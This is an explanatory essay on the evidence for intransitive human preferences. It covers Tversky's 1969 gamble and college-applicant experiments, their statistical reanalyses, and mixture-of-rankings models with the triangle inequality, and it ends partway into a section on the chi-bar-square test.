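# How robust is the evidence that human preferences are intransitive?

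## What is a preference cycle, and why does it rule out an ordinal ranking?

A person has a preference cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Most theories of choice in economics and psychology assume that people obey the rule, and since the 1950s experimenters have looked for people who do not. In one of the two best-known sets of findings, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some students chose between gambles in cycles. In the other, economists later reported the kind of cycle that regret theory predicts. In that theory, the value of an option depends on what the rejected option would have paid. Most researchers considered the matter settled for decades. Then, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and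 those of more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference was still lacking. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a preference and what counts as a cycle.

### Preferences and ordinal scales

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a person or group, and comparative because it relates one item to another, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a single item. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) picture a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she ticks one of three statements: "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x", or "I regard them as equally desirable". The first two express strict preference, and the third expresses indifference.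 She weakly prefers x to y if she strictly prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) uses apples, bananas and cherries as its example. A person's preferences over the three fruits are complete if, for each pair, she either prefers one fruit or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, she also weakly prefers apples to cherries, and the same holds for every other ordering of the three. If weak preference is transitive, so are strict preference and indifference.

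An ordinal ranking orders the options from best to worst, with ties allowed, but doesn't show how much better one is than another. In numbers, it is a scale u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person weakly prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scoring the fruit 3, 2 and 1 gives the same ranking as scoring them 500, 2 and −17.

On a finite or countable set of options, such a scale exists if and only if weak preference is complete and transitive. Preferences that follow a scale must be complete because any two numbers can be ordered, and transitive because the relation "at least as large as" is transitive. To prove the converse for finitely many options, Osborne and Rubinstein first assign the number 1 to the worst options, meaning those that every other option is at least as good as. They then set these aside, assign 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until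 every option has a number. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a worst option at every stage.

Columbia University's lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* extend the result to countably infinite sets and show that it can fail for larger ones. Suppose each option consists of a real number and a label, 1 or 2, and a person always wants the larger number, using the label only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no numerical scale can represent them. Each real number would need its own gap on the scale, between its two labels, and a scale has room for only countably many separate gaps. Experiments on transitivity use a handful of options, so this exception doesn't affect them.

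With a cycle the argument takes one line. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her scale would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and no number is greater than itself. The bottom-up construction fails at its first step, because none of the three options is worst: each of them beats one of the others.

Some failures of transitivity still allow a weaker kind of numerical scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one a single grain sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between every cup and the next while clearly preferring the first to the last. Her indifference is intransitive, so no scale can give equal numbers to cups she is indifferent between and higher numbers to cups she prefers. But a scale with a threshold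 can still represent her preferences, so that she prefers x to y when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than some set amount. A cycle of strict preferences can't be represented even this way, because whatever the threshold, each option would need a larger number than the next, and the first would need a larger number than itself.

### A cycle, a missing preference and a change of mind

A person who cannot compare two options has incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the extinction of the giant panda would be worse than the destruction of the pyramids at Giza. In other cases, the person can compare the options after thinking or learning more about them. If the preferences she does have contain no cycle, we can still rank the options with numbers that respect all of those preferences, usually in several ways. Someone choosing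 on her behalf could use any of these rankings without going against her preferences. If her preferences contain a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

A cycle counts against transitivity only if the person holds all the preferences in it at the same time. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries in March, but cherries to apples in June, may have changed their mind and had a transitive ranking in each month. Regenwetter and colleagues call this variability and distinguish it from structural inconsistency, in which preferences held at a single moment conflict with the axioms.

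Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, lists answers that the standard questionnaire does not allow, including "They are incomparable", "I have no opinion" and "sometimes I prefer x, but usually I prefer y". Laboratory experiments are usually stricter. In a two-alternative forced choice, participants must pick one option and cannot declare indifference, so a participant with no preference leaves the same kind of record as one with a firm preference.

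Choice is only evidence of preference. Osborne and Rubinstein treat preference as a mental attitude that a person can have without making a choice, such as towards the weather or towards paintings in a museum she will never visit. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental attitude and defining preference by choice. On that view, in its simplest form, a cycle of choices would be a cycle of preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. If preference is distinct from choice, an experimenter who sees a cycle of choices still has to work out what produced it.

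### Why one observed cycle proves little

People who face the same pair of options several times often choose x on some occasions and y on others. Tversky (1969) pointed out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that they do so even when there is no sign that their tastes have shifted through learning or the order of the questions. The transitivity axiom contains no probabilities, so it can't be used on its own to interpret the choices of a person who picks x seven times out of ten.

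People can easily make cyclic choices without having cyclic preferences. Three forced choices, one for each pair of three options, can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles. A person who has no preference and tosses a coin each time will therefore produce a cycle in one triple out of four on average. If she instead has a firm ranking but chooses against it by mistake with probability e, independently on each choice, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e). If she makes a mistake one time in ten, that is 9 percent. In a group of 100 such people, about nine would appear to have intransitive preferences, even though all 100 have a consistent ranking.

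Long questionnaires make this worse. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 questions about nine holiday packages, which varied in city, hotel, food and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15 percent of the responses had no violations of transitivity. The median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples. But a person with a perfect ranking who slips on one question in twenty has only about a 16 percent chance of answering all 36 without a slip. This comparison is rough, because some slips only swap two neighbours in the ranking, which gives another transitive ranking. The count also includes violations that involve answers of indifference, which need not be cycles of strict preference. Some of the inconsistency was plainly an effect of wording. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in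 a different order. Almost everyone rated these two as equally desirable, yet a quarter of the respondents were inconsistent when they compared each of them with a third package. That result is hard to explain by slips alone, but it does not show that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Even a careful count of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from having a perfect ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine two people who compare objects numbered 0 to 101 and prefer the larger number in every pair but one. The first person prefers 0 to 2, which creates one cycle. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 cycles, one for each number in between. Yet both are one reversal away from a perfect ranking.

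### Luce's challenge

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce described this as an unsolved problem for his whole field in *Several Unresolved Conceptual Problems of Mathematical Psychology* (Luce, 1997). Measurement theory starts from comparisons and proves when a numerical scale exists, but it unrealistically assumes that the data are free of noise. Statistics handles noise but typically starts from data that are already numbers. Nobody knew how to combine the two. In practice, Luce observed, researchers often asked for the same comparison many times and treated the person's most frequent choice as her true order.

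Regenwetter and colleagues turned Luce's complaint into two requirements for any claim of intransitivity. A researcher must recast the transitivity axiom as a probabilistic model of the choice probabilities a transitive person could have, and then test that model on the data with statistical methods suited to it.

Tversky gave the first widely used answer to the modelling part. He proposed that a person prefers x to y if and only if P(x over y), the probability that she chooses x when offered x and y, is greater than one half. With this definition, the axiom becomes a condition called weak stochastic transitivity: if a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then she chooses x over z at least half the time.

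The proportions in the following two examples come from Regenwetter and colleagues, applied here to fruit. Suppose a person chooses apples over bananas 90 percent of the time, bananas over cherries 90 percent of the time, and apples over cherries 70 percent of the time. All three proportions are above one half, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Suppose instead that she chooses apples over bananas two thirds of the time and bananas over cherries two thirds of the time, but apples over cherries only one third of the time. Her majority choices now form a cycle, so weak stochastic transitivity fails.

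As Ranyard and colleagues explain, the condition is equivalent to the existence of a scale U on which U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when P(x over y) is at least one half. This extends the representation result from preferences to majority choices. The condition also follows from the natural assumption that a person has one fixed ranking and reports it with occasional errors, as long as she errs less than half the time on every pair. Tversky made the stronger claim that inconsistency alone could not account for a violation.

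That last claim is contested, because weak stochastic transitivity is about majorities of choices, and a majority need not match what the person preferred on any single occasion. In a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend abandoning the condition as a model of individual preference, chiefly because a person who moves between several transitive rankings can violate it. The condition also treats a person who chooses x with probability 0.500001 as having the same preference as a person who always chooses x.

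The testing problem remains even for researchers who accept the condition, because they must infer choice probabilities from the proportions they observe in a limited number of trials. The person who tosses a coin on every trial satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, since all her choice probabilities are exactly one half. Yet if she faces each of three pairs an odd number of times, her observed majorities will form a cycle one time in four, however large that number is. Testing each pair separately doesn't solve this, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore want a single test of all the constraints together.

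### What depends on transitivity

Under expected utility theory, each gamble has a number, the average of the values of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and people choose the gamble with the highest number. Prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people actually choose, uses outcomes and probabilities differently in the calculation, but it still gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Any theory built this way implies transitivity, because numbers are transitively ordered. A real cycle of preferences would therefore count against all of these theories, and no change to the formula for the values would let them account for it.

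Theories that allow cycles drop the assumption that each option has a value independent of the alternatives. In regret theory, and in the attribute-by-attribute comparisons that Tversky studied, how good an option looks depends on what it is compared with. Evidence of cycles has been one of the main reasons to take such theories seriously as accounts of human choice. Regenwetter and colleagues note that rules of thumb for comparing options one attribute at a time would lose much of their empirical support if preferences turned out to be transitive.

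The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, in which a trader charges a person with such preferences for one swap after another until she is back where she started. The experiments test whether people have cyclic preferences, which is a separate question. Tversky listed seven earlier studies of preference, published between 1953 and 1962, that had tested weak stochastic transitivity, and none had found a significant violation.

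## What did Tversky find in 1969?

Tversky suspected that earlier experimenters had missed violations of transitivity partly because they had no theory that predicted where they would occur. He started from a choice rule that produces cycles and designed his options around it. He aimed to show that reliable cycles could be produced at all, and said explicitly that he was not testing whether human preferences are transitive in general.

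### The lexicographic semiorder

The rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it decides by the most important attribute. If the difference on that attribute is too small, they decide by the next one. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, compare the lexicographic part to alphabetizing words, where we look at the second letter only if the first letters are the same. The semiorder part is the threshold below which the person ignores a difference.

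Tversky illustrated the rule with three options that vary on two attributes, where ε is the threshold on the first.

| Option | Attribute I | Attribute II |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Options x and y differ by ε on attribute I, which does not exceed the threshold, so the person chooses by attribute II and prefers x to y. For the same reason, the person prefers y to z. But x and z differ by 2ε on attribute I, which exceeds the threshold, so the person chooses by attribute I and prefers z to x.

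An employer could reasonably follow this rule. She may care far more about intelligence than experience but know that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' IQ scores differ by three points or less, she might hire the more experienced one. With enough candidates, this policy can make her preferences circular.

### Five gambles

In Experiment I, students chose between gambles that offered some chance of winning a sum of money and otherwise paid nothing.

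| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's payoff as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Students could easily compare payoffs but had to judge the chances by eye. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in chance and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large.

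Ranyard and colleagues explain that the student's threshold determines where the switch comes. With a threshold of 3/24, the student goes by the chance of winning only when choosing between a and e, so every cycle has to include a choice of e over a. With a threshold of 2/24, the student also goes by the chance of winning when choosing between a and d and between b and e. A student with a threshold of 4/24 or more would always take the higher payoff, and one with a threshold below 1/24 would always take the better chance, so neither would have a cycle.

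Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session, where they chose between the gambles in each of the four neighbouring pairs, and between a and e, three times. A gamble counted as preferred if the student chose it at least twice. Eight students qualified for the main experiment by preferring the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferring e to a.

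These eight came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they faced all ten pairs four times, so each person made 20 choices per pair in total. These were mixed with choices between other gambles, which made it harder to remember earlier answers. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Subject 1 chose the row gamble over the column gamble in the following proportions.

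| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | .75 | .70 | .45 | .15 |
| b | | .85 | .65 | .40 |
| c | | | .80 | .60 |
| d | | | | .85 |

In neighbouring pairs, this student took the higher payoff at least three quarters of the time, but between a and e, only 3 times in 20. The student's majority choices therefore formed a cycle: a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

The observed choice proportions of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of the violations were significant at the 5 percent level in Tversky's test. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted. He argued that random choices should have produced as many violations in the opposite direction.

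He also tested the semiorder and rejected it for only one student. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the version he tested restricted choices in only five of the ten pairs, the four neighbouring ones and the extreme one, and he had selected the students for their choices in those same pairs. The result shows that most of them kept choosing as they had in the screening, which they could have done without using the semiorder. However, one student described very nearly that rule in an interview afterwards.

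Tversky gave 36 other students the same five-pair check with three sets of gambles to see how much the results depended on the spacing of the gambles. Thirteen met the screening criterion with the original set. Only 6 met it when he made the steps in probability larger, and 8 when he made the steps in payoff smaller. A student who tossed a coin on every trial would meet the criterion with probability 5/32, so about six out of 36 such students would meet it by chance. The altered sets therefore produced little more than the chance number, which suggests that cycles of this kind, if they appear at all, appear with carefully chosen options.

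### Fifteen judges of college applicants

In Experiment II, Tversky described hypothetical college applicants by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants with higher intellectual ability always ranked lower on the other two scales. In a preliminary session, 36 undergraduates compared all 45 pairs of ten applicants. Tversky selected the 15 who chose mostly by emotional stability and social facility when the difference in intellectual ability was small, and mostly by intellectual ability when it was large.

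He then used each student's 45 choices to estimate that student's threshold, the difference in intellectual ability at which the student switched. From these estimates he built four new sets of five applicants and gave each student the set that matched their threshold. Neighbouring applicants in the set differed by less than the threshold, and applicants at opposite ends differed by more. About two weeks later the students compared the new applicants, three times per pair.

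Three repetitions were too few for the test Tversky had used on the gambles, so he compared the observed share of intransitive triples with the share expected under each model. Across the 15 students, 30.7 percent of triples were intransitive. The expected share was 19.9 percent under the best-fitting probabilities for weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2 percent under those for the semiorder. Fourteen of the 15 students had more intransitive triples than weak stochastic transitivity implied for them.

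The close match with the semiorder is impressive, but the instructions nearly described it. The students read that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other factors also had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. A student who took this seriously had good reason to ignore small differences in intellectual ability. The experiment shows that people can follow such a rule and that their choices are then intransitive, but it provides little evidence of how often they would adopt the rule if nobody had suggested it.

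### Cycles that use all the information

Someone who follows a semiorder ignores part of the information in some choices. Tversky showed that cycles can also arise when a person uses all of it. In his additive difference model, the person compares two options attribute by attribute, weighs each difference, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y when

φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] > 0.

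Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the subjective value of option x on attribute i, and the difference function φᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or a disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so a difference in favor of x counts as much as an equal difference in favor of y.

Suppose a person compares two options by squaring their difference on the first attribute, keeping its sign, and taking their difference on the second as it is. Let the options be x = (0, 3), y = (1, 1.5) and z = (2, 0). Between x and y, y's advantage on the first attribute is 1² = 1 and x's advantage on the second is 1.5, so she prefers x. Between y and z, the advantages are again 1 and 1.5, so she prefers y. Between x and z, z's advantage is 2² = 4 and x's is 3, so she prefers z. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, even though she used every value.

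Tversky proved exactly when the model avoids this:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t, meaning that the two difference functions are the same apart from the unit of measurement.
- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ.

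The two-attribute condition works because the person then compares φ₂(tδ₁) with φ₂(−δ₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, the result depends only on whether tδ₁ + δ₂ is positive. This is the same as giving each option a total score and choosing the option with the higher score. With linear functions, the same is true for any number of attributes.

With three attributes, using the same function for each is no longer enough to guarantee transitivity. Suppose a person squares each difference, keeps its sign and adds the results, and that she compares the options (4, 4, 4), (1, 6, 6), (3, 3, 8) and (5, 5, 5). She prefers the first to the second, because it leads by 3 on one attribute and trails by 2 on the other two, and 9 is more than 4 + 4. For the same reason she prefers the second to the third and the third to the fourth. But she also prefers the fourth to the first, because it is better on every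 attribute, so her preferences are intransitive.

The semiorder is a limiting case of the model, in which one difference function is flat up to the threshold. Almost any other departure from linearity also leads to cycles, and there is no obvious reason for people's difference functions to be exactly linear. Tversky thought the theorem made intransitive preferences more plausible.

The theorem shows only that a cycle exists somewhere among the options the model covers, so any particular handful of options may contain none. An experimenter who doesn't know the difference functions would find it very hard to locate the cycles. The theorem also applies only to people who compare options in this way, not to those who value each option separately.

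### What was wrong with the chi-square test

The claim that people really had cyclic preferences rested mainly on Experiment I, and there on a likelihood ratio test. Tversky calculated how probable each student's choices were under the best-fitting probabilities of any kind, and again under probabilities that obeyed weak stochastic transitivity. He obtained the second figure by replacing each proportion on the wrong side of one half with exactly one half. With 20 choices per pair, replacing a proportion p adds

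40 [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

to the test statistic. For Subject 1 he replaced .45, .40 and .15, which add 0.2, 0.8 and 10.8, for a total of 11.82. Nearly all the evidence against this student's transitivity came from the single pair a and e. He compared the total with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each replaced proportion, and found that a value so large had a probability below 1 percent.

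Falmagne and Iverson (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed that this comparison was invalid. The standard chi-square result applies to hypotheses that fix parameters at particular values, whereas weak stochastic transitivity only restricts which side of one half the probabilities fall on. With five gambles, the ten majorities can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 120 are transitive. The hypothesis therefore consists of 120 regions of possible probabilities, and when a student's proportions fall outside them, the best-fitting point lies on a boundary. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that the test statistic doesn't in general follow an ordinary chi-square distribution there.

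This can turn a significant result into an insignificant one. For example, a student might almost always take the higher payoff in the four neighbouring pairs, and take it just over half the time in the other six. She would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But by chance, her observed proportions would usually fall on the wrong side of one half in two or three of those six pairs, and each of these would increase the test statistic. The statistic would reach 7.36, the value Tversky reported for Subject 6, about 8 percent of the time. Tversky put that probability below 1 percent because he counted only the one proportion that fell on the wrong side.

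The calculation has another problem, which readers can check from the published proportions. The test should compare each student with the transitive ranking that fits best, and Tversky did not always use it. Subject 4's statistic, the largest of all at 15.94, comes from replacing .65 (b over c), .70 (c over d) and .85 (d over e), which compares the student with the ranking e, d, c, b, a. The ranking d, e, b, c, a conflicts with only one of the ten proportions, the .70 for c over d, and gives a statistic of about 3.3. This is below the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 even for a single degree of freedom. For Subject 2, the ranking b, c, d, e, a lowers the statistic from 7.84 to about 4.5, with three proportions replaced, and that is not significant either. So two of the five significant violations are not significant even under the distribution Tversky used.

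According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations remained significant in the 1985 reanalysis. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, call that analysis conservative and report that three are significant under more accurate methods developed since.

Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still reported the violations he found, whether of transitivity or of rational choice models in general, as established.

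### Why a Bayesian analysis reached the opposite verdict

In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalyzed the same data with a Bayesian method. Regenwetter and colleagues report that the model corresponding to Tversky's conclusions did best among those compared. Birnbaum and Gutierrez describe a 2006 paper by the same three researchers that also concluded that the data violated weak stochastic transitivity. Iverson had worked on the 1985 correction, whose conclusion these papers reversed.

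In a significance test, the researcher assumes that weak stochastic transitivity holds, and rejects it only if the choices would be improbable even under the transitive probabilities that fit them best. In a Bayesian comparison, she instead calculates how probable the choices were under each model, averaged over all the choice probabilities that the model allows.

A single pair shows how a significance test and a Bayesian comparison can differ. Suppose a student chooses a over e 6 times in 20, and the hypothesis is that the true probability is at least one half. If it were exactly one half, six or fewer choices of a would occur 5.8 percent of the time, so a test at the 5 percent level would not reject the hypothesis. But if we treat all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, the same choices favour a value below one half by about 25 to 1. The significance test uses only the value most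 favourable to the hypothesis, one half, while the Bayesian comparison also counts the values above it, many of which fit badly.

The Bayesian method also favours precise predictions when they are correct. A model that allows only the predicted cycle concentrates its probability on a small region, so it gains a lot of support if the choices fall there. The result therefore depends on which models the researcher compares and how likely she considers the various probabilities before seeing the data. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the 2005 comparison left out the model they favour, in which a person moves between several transitive rankings. This objection is strong because such a person can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

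The Bayesian result has held up, though, as a description of the majority choices. Ranyard and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model with unrestricted probabilities, and found strong evidence against transitivity for six of the eight students. Ranyard and colleagues also note that, for five of the six students with observed violations, a model that obeys weak stochastic transitivity and one that violates it can both fit well. Twenty choices per pair are not many when the proportions that matter are .40 or .45.

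### Did the screening create the result?

Critics have often pointed out that the eight students were not a random sample. Birnbaum and Gutierrez write that Tversky tested 22 people beforehand and kept the eight who were most intransitive. Tversky gives the number tested as 18, and he kept everyone who met a criterion rather than a fixed number of top scorers. He argued that selecting people by an independent criterion is irrelevant to whether any one of them consistently violates weak stochastic transitivity.

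He was right on that narrow point. The main experiment used fresh choices, so a student who passed the screening by luck had no special tendency to produce a cycle in the following weeks. Regenwetter and colleagues call the students cherry-picked and ask whether a single significant violation among them might be a false alarm. It might be, but the screening has little to do with that. If all eight students were transitive and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about a third of the time, but three or more less than 1 percent of the time, so it matters a great deal whether the correct number of significant violations is one or three.

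Because Tversky screened the students, his results can't be used to estimate how common cycles are among Harvard students, let alone people in general. Six of the eight students he selected violated weak stochastic transitivity, but nobody tested the ten he rejected. If none of those ten would have violated it, the figure would be six out of 18.

It also affects which students are selected. A student who ranks the gambles by payoff but can hardly decide between a and e will pass about half the time. Such students are close to the boundary of weak stochastic transitivity, where the statistical test is hardest to get right.

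Ranyard and colleagues see the screening more favorably, as a prediction that eight of the 18 students would violate weak stochastic transitivity. Five of the eight then did, by Tversky's test. The prediction would be more convincing if the ten students who failed the screening had gone through the same five weeks as a comparison group, because we would then know whether they had fewer cycles.

### The early replications

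Four studies count as early replications: Montgomery (1977), Ranyard (1977), Lindman and Lyons (1978), and Budescu and Weiss (1987). Birnbaum and Gutierrez list all but Ranyard's as reproducing Tversky's results, and Ranyard and colleagues list all but Lindman and Lyons's. Ranyard and Montgomery also led the recent reanalyses, although other groups did much of the statistical work those reanalyses draw on.

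The replications make it unlikely that the pattern was peculiar to Tversky's eight Harvard students, but they share the original study's weaknesses. Regenwetter and colleagues say that Montgomery and Ranyard also reported only preselected participants, and that their samples were extremely small, perhaps too small for the corrected test. Ranyard and colleagues left Ranyard's 1977 data out of their reanalysis because his sample was rather small and he had collected fewer than ten repetitions per pair. They would have included Budescu and Weiss's data but could not obtain the choice proportions. Ranyard's 1977 study and Budescu and Weiss's study both relied on counts of cyclic triples, which cannot separate cyclic preferences from noise.

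Montgomery asked his participants to think aloud, which gave evidence of their reasoning that choice proportions cannot provide. Ranyard and colleagues quote one participant who took a gamble because the gain in payoff outweighed the loss in the chance of winning. This person was weighing one difference against the other, as in the additive difference model, rather than ignoring the smaller one. The remark is good evidence that some people compare gambles attribute by attribute. Whether such comparisons produce cycles depends on the shape of people's difference functions, which can't be inferred from the remark.

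## Can choices form a cycle when every ranking behind them is transitive?

Choices can form a cycle if the ranking changes from one choice to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student called Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two places each time they meet. He picks the two from the alumni center, the business library and the coffee shop. After facing each pair 30 times, she has chosen the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, and Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

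Her explanation is that she always picks the nearer place, but teaches in a different building each day.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Her ranking by distance is transitive every day. But the alumni center is nearer than the library on two days out of three, the library is nearer than the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop is nearer than the alumni center on two out of three.

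The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785. If three voters hold the three rankings in the table, two of them prefer the alumni center to the library, two prefer the library to the coffee shop, and two prefer the coffee shop to the alumni center. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which counts a person's repeated choices as votes and requires the majorities to be transitive. A person whose rankings change can therefore fail the test in the same way as Condorcet's electorate.

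The same mistake can happen with groups. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued for the priority heuristic, a rule of thumb that predicts some cycles, because it matched more majority choices across participants than its rivals did. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the majorities could match such a rule perfectly even if no participant used it.

### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

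Jim's adviser fits what Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model. Each time the person chooses, she follows one transitive ranking, but which ranking she has in mind is a matter of chance. P(x over y) is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y. The adviser has three rankings, each with a probability of one third. Forced choices don't allow ties, so the model for those experiments uses only linear orders, which are rankings without ties.

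The model doesn't restrict how likely each ranking is, so a person could hold one ranking 95 percent of the time or hold each of a hundred rankings equally often. But the model doesn't allow for mistakes, so all the variation in her choices must come from changes in her ranking. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* notes that the model is equivalent to one in which each option has a numerical utility that fluctuates at random, provided that two options never have exactly the same utility.

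Even with so much freedom, a mixture can't produce every pattern of choices. Suppose a person has x above y for a share P(x over y) of the time, and y above z for a share P(y over z). If the two shares add up to more than 1, they must overlap for at least P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1 of the time. During the overlap she has x above y and y above z, so she also has x above z. Therefore

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

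Rearranging the terms gives the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser of Jim's friend Bob chose the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent. These proportions satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but .9 + .9 − .7 = 1.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. If Bob's adviser always chose the nearest place, he would choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, wherever he taught. For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, and those of Bob's adviser do the reverse, so neither condition implies the other.

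The inequality also limits how strong a majority cycle can be. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in a mixture of rankings the three choice probabilities average at most two thirds. Jim's adviser has the strongest cycle that such a mixture can produce with three options. With five options, a ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in a cycle, so the average can be as high as 80 percent.

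Bob's adviser could have a fixed, transitive ranking and still produce exactly the record described. He might always prefer the alumni center to the library and the library to the coffee shop, but choose wrongly 10 percent of the time in two of the pairs and 30 percent of the time in the third. Regenwetter and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that, of the two advisers, only Bob's could have his rationality questioned. A violation of the triangle inequality shows that the choices didn't come from an error-free mixture of rankings, but it doesn't by itself show that the person's preferences form a cycle.

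### Why five gambles are manageable and eight are not

The triangle inequalities hold for every mixture of rankings. To test the model, researchers also need the converse, that any probabilities that satisfy the inequalities could have come from some mixture.

We can picture the converse for three options. They form three pairs, so we can plot a person's three choice probabilities as a point in a cube. At each of the eight corners, the person always makes the same choice from each pair. Six corners correspond to the six possible rankings, and the other two correspond to the two possible cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners. These averages fill the cube except for a pyramid at each cycle corner, and the triangle inequalities cut off exactly those pyramids. The pyramids take up a third of the cube, whereas weak stochastic transitivity rules out a quarter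 of it.

With five options there are ten pairs, 120 rankings and 20 triangle inequalities. Mathematicians have proved that satisfying the inequalities is still sufficient for the probabilities to fit the model. Only about 5 percent of the possible combinations of probabilities satisfy them, so the model is much easier to contradict than its flexibility suggests. According to the companion paper, the economists Loomes and Sugden wrote in 1995 that a model of this kind was "difficult to reject".

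With six options, the triangle inequalities no longer guarantee that a mixture of rankings could produce the choices. Suppose the options are x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a person always chooses y₂ and y₃ over x₁, y₁ and y₃ over x₂, and y₁ and y₂ over x₃, and tosses a coin for every other pair. Every triangle inequality holds. But a ranking with x₁ above y₁ and x₂ above y₂ would have to run x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and back to x₁, which is impossible. The same is true of the other pairs of x's, so each ranking can put at most one x above the y with the same number. The probabilities of those three preferences can therefore add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could produce the choices.

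Further inequalities exclude cases like this, but the number of constraints grows rapidly with the number of options. Six options require 910 constraints and seven require 87,472. For eight, researchers know of at least 488 million. Most experiments on transitivity, including Tversky's, use five options or fewer.

### The chi-bar-square test

If a person's observed proportions satisfy all the inequalities, the mixture model fits them perfectly and no test is needed. If they don't, the researcher has to decide whether chance could explain the violations. She finds the probabilities allowed by the model that best fit the choices, then calculates the same kind of likelihood ratio statistic that Tversky used. These best-fitting probabilities always lie on the surface of the allowed region, so a chi-square test has the same problem here as it did in Tversky's analysis.

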